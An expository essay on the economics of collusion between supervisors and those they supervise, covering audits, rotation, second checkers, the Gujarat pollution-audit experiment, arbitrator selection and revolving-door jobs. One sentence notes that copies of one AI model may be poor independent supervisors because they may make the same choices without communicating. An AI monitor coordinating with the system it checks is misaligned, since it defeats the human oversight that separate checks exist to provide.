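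The agency's incentives also change, because a court will reverse its decision if customers find proof of a lie. Suppose the firm's favours are worth 50 to the agency's officials, who lose an income of 150 if caught lying. They will be honest only if customers check at least a quarter of the reports of high costs, since 0.75 × 50 = 0.25 × 150. Some lying remains, because customers would stop checking if the agency never lied. Laffont and Tirole also found that a higher official salary reduces the checking needed, and that subsidising customers' investigations reduces lying but does not increase checking.

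The ban's drawback is that, at a price of 9 or 11, some people who would have paid 6 go without a service that costs 5 to provide. The paper therefore doesn't recommend the ban in general. The ban works best when customers can investigate cheaply and favours are an inefficient way to reward the agency, and worst when there is little uncertainty about the firm's costs. In some cases the best choice is not to regulate the monopoly at all.

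The wider reason for the ban is to prevent deals that satisfy both the firm and its customers at taxpayers' expense. Under the ban, every dollar the firm gains comes from its customers, so the two sides watch each other.

Rules also waste the skill of supervisors who would have used it well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 2004 model by Maskin and Tirole in which some officials care about leaving a good legacy and others don't. In the model, voters should decide simple questions. Elected politicians should decide questions that need expertise if results appear quickly, because voters can then remove bad politicians. Long-serving experts such as judges should decide when expertise matters and nobody can soon tell whether a decision was right, or when a majority might exploit a minority. Long service protects independence in this model, but it is a danger in the next group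 of arguments.

### Short appointments and rotation

Side contracts rely on trust, which takes time to develop. Laffont and Tirole note that frequent moves between regulatory jobs make this harder for officials and firms. In their terms, rotation lowers *k*. If it reduced *k* from 0.5 to 0.3 in the inspector example, the reward for each proof would fall from 50 to 30. New inspectors know the sites less well and would probably find proof less often, but the buyer would still gain as long as they found it on at least 43% of easy jobs, compared with the usual 60%.

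Laboratory experiments support the idea that staff rotation reduces bribery. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, Abbink tested the German federal government's precaution of regularly moving its staff. Some pairs of potential bribers and officials stayed together throughout the experiment, while others changed partners at random every round. Changing partners cut bribes by almost half and harmful decisions due to bribery by about two-thirds.

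Later experiments suggest that rotation works largely by changing how officials behave, even when firms keep offering bribes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries more often took a bribe without returning the favour when it came from a stranger. German participants who played firms expected this, so they offered bribes less often and paid less. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions.

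These experiments test a much purer form of rotation than most organisations could manage. An inspector who moves every three years still has time to befriend people at the firm, and a successor may inherit a collusive arrangement between the office and the firm. The experiments also leave out rotation's main drawback, which is lost experience. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of rotation in customs services by the anti-corruption research centre U4, warns that moving officers between offices strains resources and can reduce efficiency in both the short and the long term. It advises against using one scheme for all customs services and recommends combining rotation with other safeguards.

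Short terms at the top can also discourage investment. Tirole's example is a firm that supplies a government for two years and can invest in the first year to lower its costs in the second. Suppose its yearly cost is either 60 or 100, and investing 25 would reduce 100 to 60. The investment is worthwhile because it saves 40. But if a new government takes over in the second year and can set a new price, it will see the lower cost and pay only 60. The firm wouldn't recover its 25, so it doesn't invest. A two-year contract with a second-year price of 85 would cover the investment and save taxpayers 15 compared with paying 100.

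A captured government could use the same two-year contract to promise 100 to a friendly firm whose cost was 60 all along. Taxpayers would then lose 40 in the second year, which an honest successor could have prevented under a one-year contract. If half of firms start with high costs, long contracts are better for taxpayers only if fewer than about 27% of governments are captured. Tirole adds that elections lower this risk somewhat, because voters may take a high price as a sign of capture. The example applies to any supervisor whose decisions bind its successors. The more an agent must invest based on a ruling, the greater the loss from letting the next supervisor reopen it.

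### The case for giving the supervisor more power

Felli and Hortala-Vallve (2011), in *Preventing Collusion through Discretion*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Tirole. They begin with Crozier's observation that employees in French bureaucracies got on well with their immediate supervisors, who had no power over them, and badly with top managers, who did. People talk freely to someone who can't use what they say, and they have to talk to arrange a secret deal.

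In their model, a worker knows their own ability, while the supervisor has only an impression of it. An able worker earns a larger rent if the supervisor reports that the worker seems less able, and only an able worker would pay for that report. Offering a bribe therefore reveals the worker's ability, as in their whistle-blowing model. Here, though, the principal lets the supervisor choose the worker's contract from a list of three. Two match the supervisor's possible impressions. The third, meant only for when the supervisor is certain that the worker is able, leaves the worker no rent and pays the supervisor a bonus equal to the cost of breaking a secret agreement.

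The prospect of the third contract deters bribes, so the principal never pays the bonus. The threat is believable because supervisors sometimes break such agreements. Felli and Hortala-Vallve cite a case from Dalton in which a supervisor had been helping workers earn large bonuses for slow work. When an urgent order arrived, the supervisor made them speed up, and output roughly quadrupled.

The supervisor's power has to be limited, but not to a choice between two contracts, because the able worker could then safely offer a bribe again. With complete freedom and a budget that depends only on output, the supervisor would pay the worker as little as possible and ignore their own impression of the worker, which the principal wanted to use. A risk-averse supervisor would also demand extra pay for bearing so much risk.

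Tirole would restrict discretion that officials can use to favour somebody, whereas the third contract only allows the supervisor to be harsher. A designer could therefore follow both pieces of advice by setting strict rules for any decision that benefits the agent and giving the supervisor some freedom to act against the agent.

The scheme works when the supervisor's information is soft and imprecise. With hard evidence, as in the inspector example or Laffont and Tirole's regulated firm, the supervisor already knows the truth when a deal becomes worthwhile. The supervisor therefore learns nothing from the agent's offer, and the principal has to rely on rewarding the supervisor and reducing the stakes.

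A supervisor with the power to harm an agent can also use it for extortion. Felli and Hortala-Vallve cut the pay of a supervisor who chooses the third contract for a worker who turns out to lack ability. They set the penalty so that a supervisor with a good impression of a worker would, on average, neither gain nor lose by choosing that contract without a bribe, and could therefore threaten the worker at no expected cost. A larger penalty would make the threat expensive without discouraging a supervisor who had learned the truth from a bribe, because that supervisor would never have to pay it.

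## Adding a second supervisor and deciding who appoints it

The measures so far either pay a single supervisor to be honest or limit the favors it can sell. A principal can also add a second supervisor to check the first, so that the threat of exposure replaces part of the reward for honesty.

### Checking the inspector

In the inspector example, the buyer paid 50 for each proof that a job was easy, which cost 15 per job on average. Suppose the buyer picks one in five of the "nothing found" reports and pays a second inspector, the checker, 40 to look again. If the inspector hid proof, the checker finds it with probability 0.6, and the buyer fines the inspector 200. The contractor keeps its 300 even if the inspector is fined, so it has no reason to approach the checker.

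An inspector who hides proof now expects to lose 0.2 × 0.6 × 200 = 24. The contractor's favours are still worth at most 50 to the inspector, so a reward of 50 − 24 = 26 is enough. Rewards then cost 0.3 × 26 = 7.8 per job. Honest inspectors find nothing on 70% of jobs, so the checks cost 0.7 × 0.2 × 40 = 5.6. The total is 13.4, compared with 15 before.

| Empty reports checked | Fine on the inspector | Reward per proof | Rewards per job | Checks per job | Total per job |
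|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | 15.0 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 1 in 5 | 100 | 38 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 17.0 |
| 1 in 5 | 200 | 26 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 13.4 |
| 5 in 12 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 1 in 5 | 400 | 2 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

The checker is worth sending only if the fine is more than about 156. Above that level, more frequent checks save money until no reward for proof is necessary, but an inspector who gets no reward has little reason to search for proof. A larger fine saves much more than extra checks do, if the inspector can pay it.

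### Keeping the checker honest

An inspector whom the checker catches hiding proof would spend up to 200 to avoid the fine. At a transfer rate of 0.5, a bribe of 200 is worth 100 to the checker, so the buyer has to promise the checker 100 for exposing hidden proof. The buyer almost never has to pay this reward, because an inspector who expects an honest checker reports the proof in the first place. If an inspector does hide proof and the checker exposes it, the fine more than covers the reward.

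The promise can still be too small or too large. If the buyer promised only 40, the inspector could buy the checker's silence for 80, so getting caught would cost the inspector 80 instead of 200. The expected loss from hiding proof would fall from 24 to 9.6, the inspector's reward would have to rise to 40.4, and the total cost would be 17.7 per job, more than with no checker. If the promise were larger than the fine, the inspector could gain by hiding proof for the checker to find and splitting the difference between the promise and the fine with the checker.

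The buyer could also make the contractor repay the 100 when the checker finds hidden proof. The contractor would then offer the inspector less, and the total cost would fall to 11.6 per job. But this would give the contractor a reason to pay the checker, so the promise would have to rise from 100 to 150.

This fine punishes hiding, so it does not affect an inspector who took a favour not to look. To stop such advance deals, the buyer would have to fine the inspector for any proof that the checker finds and the inspector missed. A reward of 26 is then enough to prevent both kinds of deal. However, honest inspectors would pay the fine through bad luck on about 24 jobs in 1,000 and would want about 4.8 more per job in wages. The fines would cover the extra wages, but the checker would also collect the promised 100 on each of those 24 jobs.

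The buyer must also keep paying for checks that find nothing. After several clean years it will be tempted to stop, and inspectors who expect this will no longer fear the fine. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) found that when a principal cannot commit to auditing in advance, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be totally useless, and even very stiff penalties for fraud do not make the audit worthwhile. They used this result to argue for independent external auditors.

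### Auditors inside and outside the firm

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, modelled a similar arrangement for shareholders who want to check on a manager. In the model, internal auditors cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive and never collude. Under the best contract, shareholders may send in the external auditor at random. According to the abstract of a working-paper version, the best contract stays the same when the external auditor is also self-interested. This fits the inspector example, where the promise that keeps the checker honest costs the buyer almost nothing.

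Kofman and Lawarree also found that punishing the manager more heavily can backfire, because the manager will then pay the auditor more for silence. If the buyer fined the contractor 60 for each job the inspector proved easy, the contractor's stake would rise from 100 to 160 and the inspector's reward from 50 to 80. Fining the inspector doesn't raise the contractor's stake. It does raise what the inspector would pay the checker, but the buyer can counter that with a promise it seldom has to keep. This favours concentrating the penalty for a hidden deal on the supervisor when the principal can choose whom to punish.

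### Two corruptible supervisors

Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, dropped the strong assumption that external auditors never collude and asked whether two equally corruptible supervisors could control each other. They assumed a transfer rate of 1, at which rewarding a single supervisor costs as much as the supervision saves.

Suppose the rent is 100 and the principal sends two supervisors at the same time. Both learn the truth, and each can hide it only with the agent's help. The agent has to buy both of them, so it can offer each at most 50. The principal promises 60 to a supervisor who tells the truth when the other lies, and imposes a punishment equivalent to 60 on the liar. Each supervisor then faces these payoffs, on top of the ordinary wage:

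| | The other supervisor tells the truth | The other supervisor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Take the bribe and lie | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 |

Each supervisor earns more by telling the truth, whatever the other does, so both tell it and the principal pays no rewards. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if they could trust each other to lie.

The principal still has to pay a second wage for every inspection. It could save money by sending the second supervisor only after some of the empty reports and making the punishment heavier. Kofman and Lawarree found that this fails if the principal always tells the supervisors who went first, or never does. If each supervisor expects the other to take the bribe, no collusion is ever exposed, so even a very heavy punishment has no effect. The result depends on their assumption that the reward can't exceed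 the agent's rent, and they called it knife-edge.

Their solution is for the principal to tell the second supervisor that they are second only some of the time, without letting the agent know whether it has. In their model, the principal sends a second supervisor only when the first has taken a bribe and filed an empty report. A supervisor who knows they are second is therefore sure of the reward and will want a bribe at least as large, which is more than the agent can profitably pay. The first supervisor now risks exposure, so the punishment deters them again.

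Suppose the rent is again 100, the promised reward is 95 and the principal informs the second supervisor half the time. By Kofman and Lawarree's formulas, a punishment worth a little over 205 is enough if the principal sends a second supervisor after half of the empty reports. If it sends one after only a fifth of them, the punishment must be worth a little over 805. Kofman and Lawarree argue that penalties can be much larger than bribes because penalties include disgrace and prison. They suggest the scheme for bodies that outsiders can't audit, such as the US Internal Revenue Service, which may not release tax returns outside the Treasury Department.

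### When the supervisors collude with each other

The scheme depends on two supervisors who cannot talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarree think this assumption is reasonable for a government or large company that can draw on many supervisors, but add that collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly.

Suppose the inspector and the checker work in the same office and swap roles from week to week. Each can repay the other's silence with silence without spending anything, and a long series of such favours is worth more to them than a reward of 100 for a single discovery. If the buyer still pays the inspector the reduced reward of 26, the contractor can outbid it by spending a little over 52. The buyer then loses the entire saving of 30 per job and also pays 5.6 for the checks. With one inspector and a reward of 50, it would have kept 15. A second supervisor who colludes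 with the first therefore leaves the buyer worse off than having no second supervisor, because the buyer has also cut the inspector's reward.

Drawing checkers at random from a large pool makes such arrangements harder, and so does choosing them from a different organisation, where their career prospects differ. Copies of one AI model would be doubtful as separate supervisors because they may make the same choices without communicating.

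A principal can also choose supervisors whose goals conflict. Tirole asked in 1993 why governments divide control of a public firm between a spending ministry, which tends to be lenient with it, and a finance ministry, which cares mostly about the deficit. He argued that the firm behaves better because the finance ministry takes control if the deficit grows large. He also argued that advocates of rival interests produce more information about a policy than one neutral official would, as opposing lawyers do in court. Supervisors with rival interests would find it hard to agree on a report to sell, although they could still agree to shift the burden to someone neither represents.

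### Dividing what supervisors know

A principal can give two supervisors different parts of the job instead of having both examine the same thing. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting tasks among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture, because each then has less discretion. According to Kofman and Lawarree's summary of a 1994 paper, the same economists found that a supervisor's gains from side contracts grow more than proportionally with what the supervisor knows.

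Suppose that soft ground saves the contractor 40 on a site with poor access and 100 on a site with good access, where it can bring in a larger digger. An inspector who examines both the ground and the access knows which saving applies, and can charge the contractor accordingly for hiding proof of soft ground. At a transfer rate of 0.5, the buyer needs to promise the inspector a reward of 20 for proof on sites with poor access and 50 on sites with good access. If half the sites have good access, the average reward is 35 per proof.

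Now suppose one inspector examines only the ground and another only the access. The ground inspector doesn't know how much the contractor would pay. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the regulators propose the deals and ask only for what the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. The ground inspector would therefore ask for favours costing 40, and a reward of 20 would be enough on every site.

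This saving depends on the supervisors being cautious. A bolder ground inspector could ask for 100 and, if the contractor refused, report the truth and collect the 20 anyway. Laffont and Martimort say their result holds as long as the offers are "safe" ones that the firm always accepts. The saving would also disappear if the two inspectors shared their information, since together they would know as much as the single inspector did.

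Separation has other drawbacks. Martimort (1999) found in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* that having two regulators makes production less efficient and lowers the firm's rent, but also makes later renegotiation harder, which helps a government that has trouble keeping its promises.

A second regulator also changes how often honest mistakes occur, and the effect depends on whether both regulators must approve a project or either can. *Multiregulation and Development* (2013) examines this using work by Sah and Stiglitz on two kinds of error, accepting something bad and rejecting something good. Suppose each regulator makes either error 10% of the time, independently of the other. If both must approve a project, only 1% of bad projects get through, but 19% of good ones are rejected. If either can approve it alone, 19% of bad projects get through and 1% of good ones are rejected.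 Someone who adds an approval stage to prevent collusion should therefore expect to reject more good projects.

### Auditors who work for the firms they audit

In these models, the supervisors work for the principal, but in many real markets the firm under inspection chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

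Since 1996, a court order had required Gujarat's more heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm. An auditor could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the required samples. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

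The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
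- Engineering colleges that did not audit such plants repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so that average pay stayed at 45,000.

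Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups. The table gives the results for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, and for all pollutants together.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
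| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' readings over back-checks in the share meeting the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors tended to report figures just inside the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass attracts little attention. False passes fell by about 80% under the reform.

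Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed group than at plants that paid them directly. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms volunteering for the reform, or simply from higher income, which would have improved these firms' work in both groups.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the comparison group. Almost all of the fall came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. This fits the regulator's practice of threatening closure or cutting off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more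 than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Which part of the Gujarat reform worked?

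The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received all three from the start. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues' strongest evidence on any single part of the reform concerns the accuracy bonus, and it is not experimental. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year as the plants cleaned up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend, while reports at the other plants stayed flat. Nothing else in the reform changed then, but attributing the jump to the bonus assumes that the trend would otherwise have continued, and some other change at the start of the year could have had the same effect.

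They also offer more tentative evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, probably because they realised that checks could happen there too. Their reports at reformed plants did not improve, but they had expected checks there all along.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Better pay without checks would let an auditor keep the extra money and file the usual report. With checks alone, an auditor could still win new clients through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would still produce invented figures if the fee were too low to cover the sampling. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. Becker and Stigler's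 wage premium also requires a reasonable chance of an audit, because the supervisor must fear losing the premium.

The experiment does not show that random assignment alone would work, whether auditors are assigned to factories or to AI companies. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the gains might shrink if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Choosing the arbitrator

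An arbiter can drift towards one side without either party offering it anything, if that side has more influence over who gets the work. In the United States, customers who open a brokerage account generally give up the right to sue and must take disputes to arbitrators. The industry's regulator, FINRA, draws a list of arbitrators at random for each case. Each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case. Arbitrators earn nothing unless the parties select them. Since 2007, each side has been able to strike four names from a list of ten, and since 2017 six from the longer lists of public arbitrators.

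Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied roughly 5,000 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. They measured how much each arbitrator tended to award, after adjusting for the details of the case. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

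If both sides knew whom each arbitrator favoured, each would strike the other's favourites, leaving moderates. Suppose the ten names run from 1, the friendliest to the industry, to 10, the friendliest to the customer. If both sides are informed and have four strikes each, 5 and 6 remain. If the customer strikes at random, the firm still removes 7 to 10, and the remaining names average 3.5 even before the firm ranks them. In practice, industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones from the same kind of list. Brokerage firms reportedly keep their own rankings of arbitrators. A firm's advantage grew with its experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer hired a lawyer who specialised in it.

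Selection also affects how all arbitrators behave. They compete for work, and if only the firms can tell them apart, they get work by not offending firms. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this competition to the data and estimate that awards would be $60,000 higher on average if neither side had any say in the choice. About 60% of the difference comes from firms striking the arbitrators less favorable to them, and 40% from the whole pool becoming more industry-friendly. An informed customer can overcome the first problem but not the second, because every arbitrator on the list has already adjusted.

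Some reforms that look helpful to customers would make this worse. In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because each case, and therefore the firms' goodwill, would be worth more to an arbitrator. Giving both sides more strikes would also reduce awards. Both changes would help customers if customers were as well informed as the firms. These estimates come from a model rather than an actual reform, but the reasoning about pay agrees with the earlier sections. Generous pay protects a supervisor's honesty when the principal can take it away for dishonesty, but has the opposite effect when the supervised party decides who earns it. Egan and colleagues suggest weaker incentives for arbitrators, perhaps with a flat wage.

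Earlier studies of disputes between unions and employers found that arbitrators were more or less interchangeable. Both sides in those disputes use arbitration repeatedly and know the arbitrators. Letting the parties choose the arbitrator can therefore work well, but anyone evaluating such a system should check whether both sides are equally able to use it.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the issuers of the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While S&P still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the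 difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

That pattern suggests that the issuers' money influenced the ratings, but higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds evidence that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those paid by investors. Issuers' fees may have paid for better information, which the higher ratings may have reflected. Jiang and colleagues' comparison cannot settle this by itself, because it uses Moody's as the benchmark and Moody's was already charging issuers.

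Charging investors instead of issuers does not guarantee neutral ratings either. An investor who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating, and one betting against it benefits from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found in an experiment that participants' ratings leaned towards their client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

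## Influence without bribes

Under a reform like Gujarat's, the firm no longer controls the auditor's fee, so it cannot reward a lenient report with repeat business. But neither this reform nor a ban on payments stops the firm from later hiring the auditor's staff, supplying most of the facts they work from, persuading them to share its view of the business, or threatening them.

### A job as a reward

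The simplest view of later jobs treats them as delayed bribes. If the city's inspector knows that the contractor gives well-paid jobs to inspectors who found little, the inspector may go easy on the contractor without anyone discussing it. But it is not obvious why the inspector would trust the contractor to offer the job. By the time the inspector is ready to leave, the contractor already has its favourable reports and gains nothing more by paying for them.

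De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm keeps its unspoken promise to hire lenient officials because future officials are watching. Hiring is public, so when the firm hires lenient officials on good terms, their successors see that leniency is rewarded. A bribe has to stay secret, so successors can't tell whether the firm paid it. In the model, an unspoken promise of a job can therefore corrupt officials when an unspoken promise of a bribe cannot. A job offer also leaves no secret payment for investigators to find.

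In each period of the model, a firm asks for permission to make a product. An official checks whether the product is safe, reports, and then leaves the agency. The firm can credibly promise an official who reports no danger extra pay of up to

δ*q*(1 − η)*G* ÷ (1 − δ*q*η)

Here *q* is the chance that the product is unsafe, *G* is what permission is worth to the firm, η (eta) is the chance that the evidence is impossible to hide, and δ (delta) is the weight the firm gives to the next period compared with this one. In De Chiara and Schwarz's illustration, *q* is 0.5, *G* is 20 and η is 0.8. If δ is 0.9, the firm can promise up to 2.8, well above the 0.5 needed to make up for the official's trouble and risk in hiding evidence. If δ is below about 0.23, the promise is worth less than 0.5 and no official would act on it. Later jobs are therefore most dangerous where a firm deals with the agency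 often and expects to do so for years.

Che (1995) argued in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* that the prospect of an industry job can also make officials better regulators. An official who wants such a job has a reason to learn the industry, which helps with regulating it, and may regulate more aggressively to show off that knowledge. Che added that even the hope of a side contract can make an official monitor harder.

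Which effect is stronger probably depends on what employers look for. If many contractors hire former inspectors, most will care whether an inspector can assess a building site, not whether the inspector was lenient with a rival. If only one contractor is hiring, leniency towards that contractor does more for an inspector's job prospects.

### Patent examiners and bank regulators

The clearest evidence of favours to future employers comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied about a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office from 2001 to 2015. Law firms file most applications on inventors' behalf and like to hire examiners, the officials who decide whether to grant a patent. Examiners have good reason to move, because they typically earn about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years at the office, while a new patent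 attorney can earn up to $160,000. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't please a firm by picking its easy cases.

Patent examiners who later joined law firms approved applications from their future employer at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than applications from other firms. The lower estimate comes from comparing decisions by the same examiner and adjusting for each firm's success rate with other examiners.

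An examiner might simply think highly of a firm, and so both approve its applications and go to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that this would not explain:

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. The gap was about 5 points.
- They granted more patents to firms near their old university, and they also tended to find jobs there. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.
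- The leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that weaker applications got through.

The results fit the view that some examiners wanted to stay on good terms with possible employers. They do not refute Che, because Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how examiners treated different firms and so cannot tell whether the prospect of a law-firm job made examiners work harder overall or attracted better examiners. They also stress that the pattern does not imply any explicit agreement.

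The evidence on banking points the other way. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have moved if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. This gives officials a reason to favour complicated rules, so a principal who looks only for leniency could miss the harm.

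Banks also need people who understand enforcement when it is strict, so they would hire more regulators at those times even if some had been lenient to them. Lucca and colleagues call their own test naïve. The CVs show when people moved but not how they had treated any particular bank, and an official who was strict with banks in general could have been lenient with one.

De Chiara and Schwarz review work on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with similarly mixed results. Lawyers who pursued companies more aggressively were slightly more likely to join law firms, but lawyers who went on to jobs in Washington tended to be more lenient.

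The CVs also suggest that regulators find it increasingly hard to keep staff. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner. Limits on the jobs staff can take after leaving make the agency a less attractive place to start a career, so they have to be weighed against the difficulty of keeping staff.

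### Restricting later jobs

De Chiara and Schwarz compare several remedies. The principal can ban officials from the industry altogether, or pay them a bonus for evidence against the firm, as in Tirole's approach. They propose a conditional ban, which lets an official join the industry only after reporting evidence against the firm, so the firm can't use a job to reward silence.

The next table gives the benefit to society per period in their illustration, with δ at 0.9 and damage of 30 from an unsafe product. The best policy depends on how much the former official's skills are worth to the firm. The bonus also depends on how much each dollar of tax costs the economy beyond the dollar itself.

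| Policy | Skills worth 1 | Skills worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction, and some officials hide evidence | 9.95 | 11.95 |
| Ban on all industry jobs | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Conditional ban | 10.50 | 11.50 |
| Bonus of 2.3 for evidence, extra tax cost of $1 | 9.84 | 11.84 |
| Bonus of 2.3 for evidence, extra tax cost of $0.30 | 10.65 | 12.65 |

The conditional ban always beats the full ban because it keeps some of the official's skills in use. But when those skills are very valuable, doing nothing is better than losing half of them. The bonus looks poor at De Chiara and Schwarz's tax cost of $1 but best at the $0.30 that Laffont and Tirole suggest for the United States. An agency that can legally pay bonuses should therefore consider them before it restricts careers, though many agencies can't.

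The conditional ban works only if each report is clearly for or against the firm and officials cannot forge evidence. It also gives the firm a reason to neglect safety, because the ban lets it hire an official who finds a danger. Either kind of ban must also cover law firms and consultancies that could pay the official on the firm's behalf. A ban may push firms back towards bribes, so the principal has to police both hiring and bribes.

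The United States already has a limited version. De Chiara and Schwarz (2020) explained in an earlier draft that officials who work on a government contract of $10 million or more can't accept pay from the contractor for a year. Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before they take certain jobs, are more common. Senior US federal staff who earn above a set salary may not contact their former agency about its business for a year after they leave. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) describes research by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, who found that many staff keep their pay just below that threshold. In 13 agencies, including the SEC, the number of staff earning up to $5,000 less than the threshold was 263% higher than the number earning up to $5,000 more. Staff who turn down pay to avoid the restriction probably value the option it would limit.

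Kalmenovitz and his colleagues estimate that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by only about 2% and shrink the supply of staff by 0.14%. They measure leniency by how many rules an agency makes and how much those rules cost companies, so less leniency is not always better.

Other research found larger side effects among elected politicians. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, studied US state laws that make legislators wait before becoming lobbyists. The laws cut the share who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. They also reduced the number of new candidates per race from 0.92 to about 0.78, and raised the share of candidates with no opponent by 9.4 points, from 31%. Legislators differ from inspectors, but both lose something when they can't move into a later career.

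Some direct evidence suggests that restricting officials' later jobs improves their decisions. Fisman and colleagues cite a study by Brancaccio and Kang of state laws that placed such limits on officials who issue municipal bonds. The bonds became less complex, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence over their design.

### Too much information

Even a supervisor who wants no job or favours from the agent needs facts, and the agent usually has most of them. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives the example of the SEC's decision to let large investment banks use their own internal models to work out how much capital they needed. In exchange, the SEC received new powers to oversee the banks, but it barely used them. A supervisor in that position can disagree with the agent only if it can check the agent's model.

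The agent can also overwhelm a supervisor with true information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when US agencies write rules. The law requires an agency to consider everything people submit and sets almost no limit on quantity or quality. A well-funded group can therefore send technical comments, letters and petitions until the staff cannot keep up. Groups with less money drop out because they can't afford to read the record, and the agency loses the critics who would have told it which submissions to ignore. Wagner argues that this can happen even if officials are determined to resist and the industry isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

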